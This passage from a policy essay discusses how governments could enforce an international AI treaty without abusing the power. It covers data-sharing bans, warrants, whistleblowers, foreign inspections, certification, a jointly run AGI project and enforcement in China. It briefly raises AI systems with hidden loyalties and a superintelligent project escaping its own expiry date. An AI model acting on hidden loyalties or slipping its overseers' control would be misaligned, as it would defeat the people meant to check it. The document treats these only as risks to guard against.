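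The history of that law shows how such a ban can fail. Congress suspended the protection in 1942, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Congress also made tax returns confidential in 1976, after Nixon had tried to use them against his opponents, but in 2025 the tax service gave immigration authorities about 47,000 addresses. A federal judge blocked the arrangement that November as probably unlawful. Even when a court blocks further transfers, officials still know the addresses they have already received. Deleting data quickly, or not collecting them, is safer, and this is the best domestic argument for chips that report only totals.

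A complete ban on sharing would be hard to defend if an inspector came across evidence of a planned murder. Congress would probably make exceptions for serious crimes, and later add to them. It could limit the damage from these exceptions by requiring a warrant each time officials searched the records for a named person or shared information from them. The judge would need to hear from someone other than the government. Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers for this purpose in important cases, and an AI law could make such appointments routine.

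Congress could also separate the people who monitor from those who punish. An agency that does both can keep records of minor violations and use them later as leverage. American pilots, for example, have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. The regulator generally can't use these reports to punish pilots, unless a report reveals a crime or an accident. AI companies might report more near-violations under a similar rule. But the monitors would have to tell the enforcement agency immediately about a dangerous training run, and the president would still appoint the heads of both agencies.

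#### Secrecy and the legislature

A legislative committee with security clearances could examine what the public can't see. But its members may come to share the executive's enthusiasm, as those of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Congress could reduce this problem by rotating members and letting the minority party demand documents without the chairman's approval. The committee also needs a way to tell the public about an abuse. Since 1976 the Senate has had a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but it has apparently never used it.

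Oversight is also harder when evidence comes from foreign intelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's technical body borrow a common rule from intelligence sharing, under which recipients need the supplying agency's permission to pass information on. They note that this may apply even to oversight bodies. A congressional committee that asked why agents had raided a data centre might therefore be unable to see the evidence. Congress could forbid raids based on evidence its committee can't examine, but allies might then share fewer tips.

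#### Whistleblowers

Even a good committee can't ask about a project it has never heard of, so it may need whistleblowers to reveal one. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make the employees harder to silence. The papers introducing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, so a large project today has plenty of potential whistleblowers. As AI takes over more of the research, the number of people involved could fall a lot, and safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties and AI that refuses unlawful orders would matter more.

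Whistleblowers who report misconduct in AI enforcement should be able to go straight to Congress, because a legal right to complain isn't much use if the executive can intercept the complaint. In August 2019 an American intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, judged it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department said he didn't have to send it. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it in September. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

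#### Powers that expire

An expiry date works only if the right people have to agree to a renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. If enforcement powers needed a vote in Congress every two years instead, a majority in either chamber could end them, as the House did with Section 702 in June 2026.

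The draft treaty has no end date, which would make this vote harder to use. If Congress let the domestic powers lapse, the United States would soon be breaking the agreement. To leave lawfully, a country must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A president could tell Congress that it had to renew the powers or risk sanctions. The treaty already calls for a review conference every three years. It could also require members' legislatures to vote then on whether to continue, although this would give an impatient country a regular opportunity to leave.

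### Whether foreign inspectors can check a leader at home

Rival governments have a strong motive to look for a secret AI project run by the enforcer's own leader. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah for 13 years, while American inspectors monitored one in Votkinsk. Chinese inspectors at an American military data centre might similarly notice a forbidden training run that officials had hidden from Congress.

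The draft treaty gives inspectors little chance to surprise anyone powerful. The United States and China can each veto challenge inspections, the inspected state has a say in choosing the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the inspected state nor the state that requested the inspection can vote. If the AI treaty copied that rule while its council had only two members, nobody could block an inspection that one member requested of the other. That would make secret projects much easier to detect, but it would also invite each side to use inspections for spying, so the annual limit would matter more.

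Foreign inspectors would be much less helpful against other abuses. A president who used cloud records to watch journalists, or delayed a hostile company's licence, might not break any limit on AI. A foreign government that found out might keep quiet and use the information for blackmail. If it published the evidence, the president could call it foreign propaganda. The treaty could require inspectors to send their findings to the inspected country's legislature as well, which would give domestic opponents evidence to act on, though they would still have to stop the abuse themselves.

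### Technical bodies and certified states

An international technical body might be more believable than a rival. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China jointly appoint its head for four years, renewable once, and both must agree to recall the head. This gives the head more protection than a rule allowing dismissal by simple majority. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the body that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. But the head of the AI body would have little independence in other ways, since either country could veto the body's decisions.

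States could also share enforcement instead of leaving it to one country. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries whose regulators met its standards. Member countries would neither sell AI chips to uncertified countries nor buy products made with their AI. The American aviation regulator already does something similar for air safety. It downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023.

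Certification needs fewer raids and foreign inspectors, and spreads the policing among many governments. But it works through trade, so it puts little pressure on a country that makes its own chips. It could also encourage repression. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, judges countries partly on how well they prevent the financing of terrorism. Some governments used those standards as an excuse to restrict charities that criticised them, and the task force later revised its guidance to discourage this. An AI certifier that counted only violations caught would reward the same behaviour. It would need to examine warrants, appeals and complaints too, and governments might not accept that much scrutiny.

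### A shared and temporary project

If some project is going to build AI beyond the limits, several states could control it together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI would quickly reach superintelligence and in effect become a world government. The essay argues that this makes a project run by several democracies more attractive than one run by a company or a single state. If one member state became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

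Forethought would exclude authoritarian states from governing the project but give them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It argues that going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including the whole world adds only about one more. It also doubts that the United States would join a project in which every country had a vote. The argument about numbers is reasonable, but it wouldn't reassure China, which might sabotage or attack a project that could make its rivals supreme. Forethought acknowledges that danger, says it holds its conclusions weakly, and doesn't claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

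Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in proportion to its size. If shares grew with population, a country with advanced AI might create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. If the United States had 40 per cent of the votes, its partners had 60, and decisions needed 65, the United States could block any decision but would need partners with at least 25 per cent to pass one. An American president couldn't lawfully use the project alone, although physical control of the data centres might matter more than votes.

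The arrangement would also expire after some years, when the members would negotiate a permanent one. The precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which began under interim rules in 1964. Its American member started with about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40 per cent, so the United States gave up control on schedule. But Intelsat had no military power over its members, whereas a project that had become a world government could ignore its own expiry date. The members could build the deadline into the hardware, so that the chips stopped unless every member signed a new licence, but this would work only until the project could make its own chips.

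### Enforcement without independent courts

Nearly all the domestic limits depend on somebody being able to rule against the executive. In China the courts and regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped a share sale worth more than $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them the previous month. A Chinese AI regulator could probably act just as quickly against a company, but would be very unlikely to act against a project the Party's leaders wanted.

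China's leaders don't always get their way with local officials. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in some industrial provinces understated emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local governments might protect a favoured AI company in the same way. Central inspectors would make the ban work better, but they would also add to the power of national leaders whom nobody in China can check.

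In China, a law against sharing data with the security services would offer little protection, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work. Warrants and appeals would be weak for the same reason. A treaty could instead require things that outsiders can test, such as competent inspectors, complete records and access to sites. China's nuclear power industry is a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect civilian plants there, but only those that China offers, and military sites are exempt.

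The remaining limits come mostly from other countries. Foreign inspectors could look for a secret Chinese project, other approvers could refuse to change the rules on chips, and whistleblowers who managed to leave China could seek asylum. These measures protect other states from China much better than they protect Chinese citizens. If any of five governments could license a chip, Beijing couldn't shut it down remotely, but Chinese police could still cut off the electricity or arrest the owner.

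It is less clear how much harm enforcement would add. Aarne and Petrie point out that information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a state intent on it. The Chinese government would probably learn little from a register of AI chips that it couldn't already find out. Lists of researchers and compulsory interviews about their work would be more useful for repression, especially if a treaty made them look respectable. The treaty could require China to declare its chips and data centres but not its researchers. Inspectors would then be more likely to miss forbidden research that needed only a few chips.
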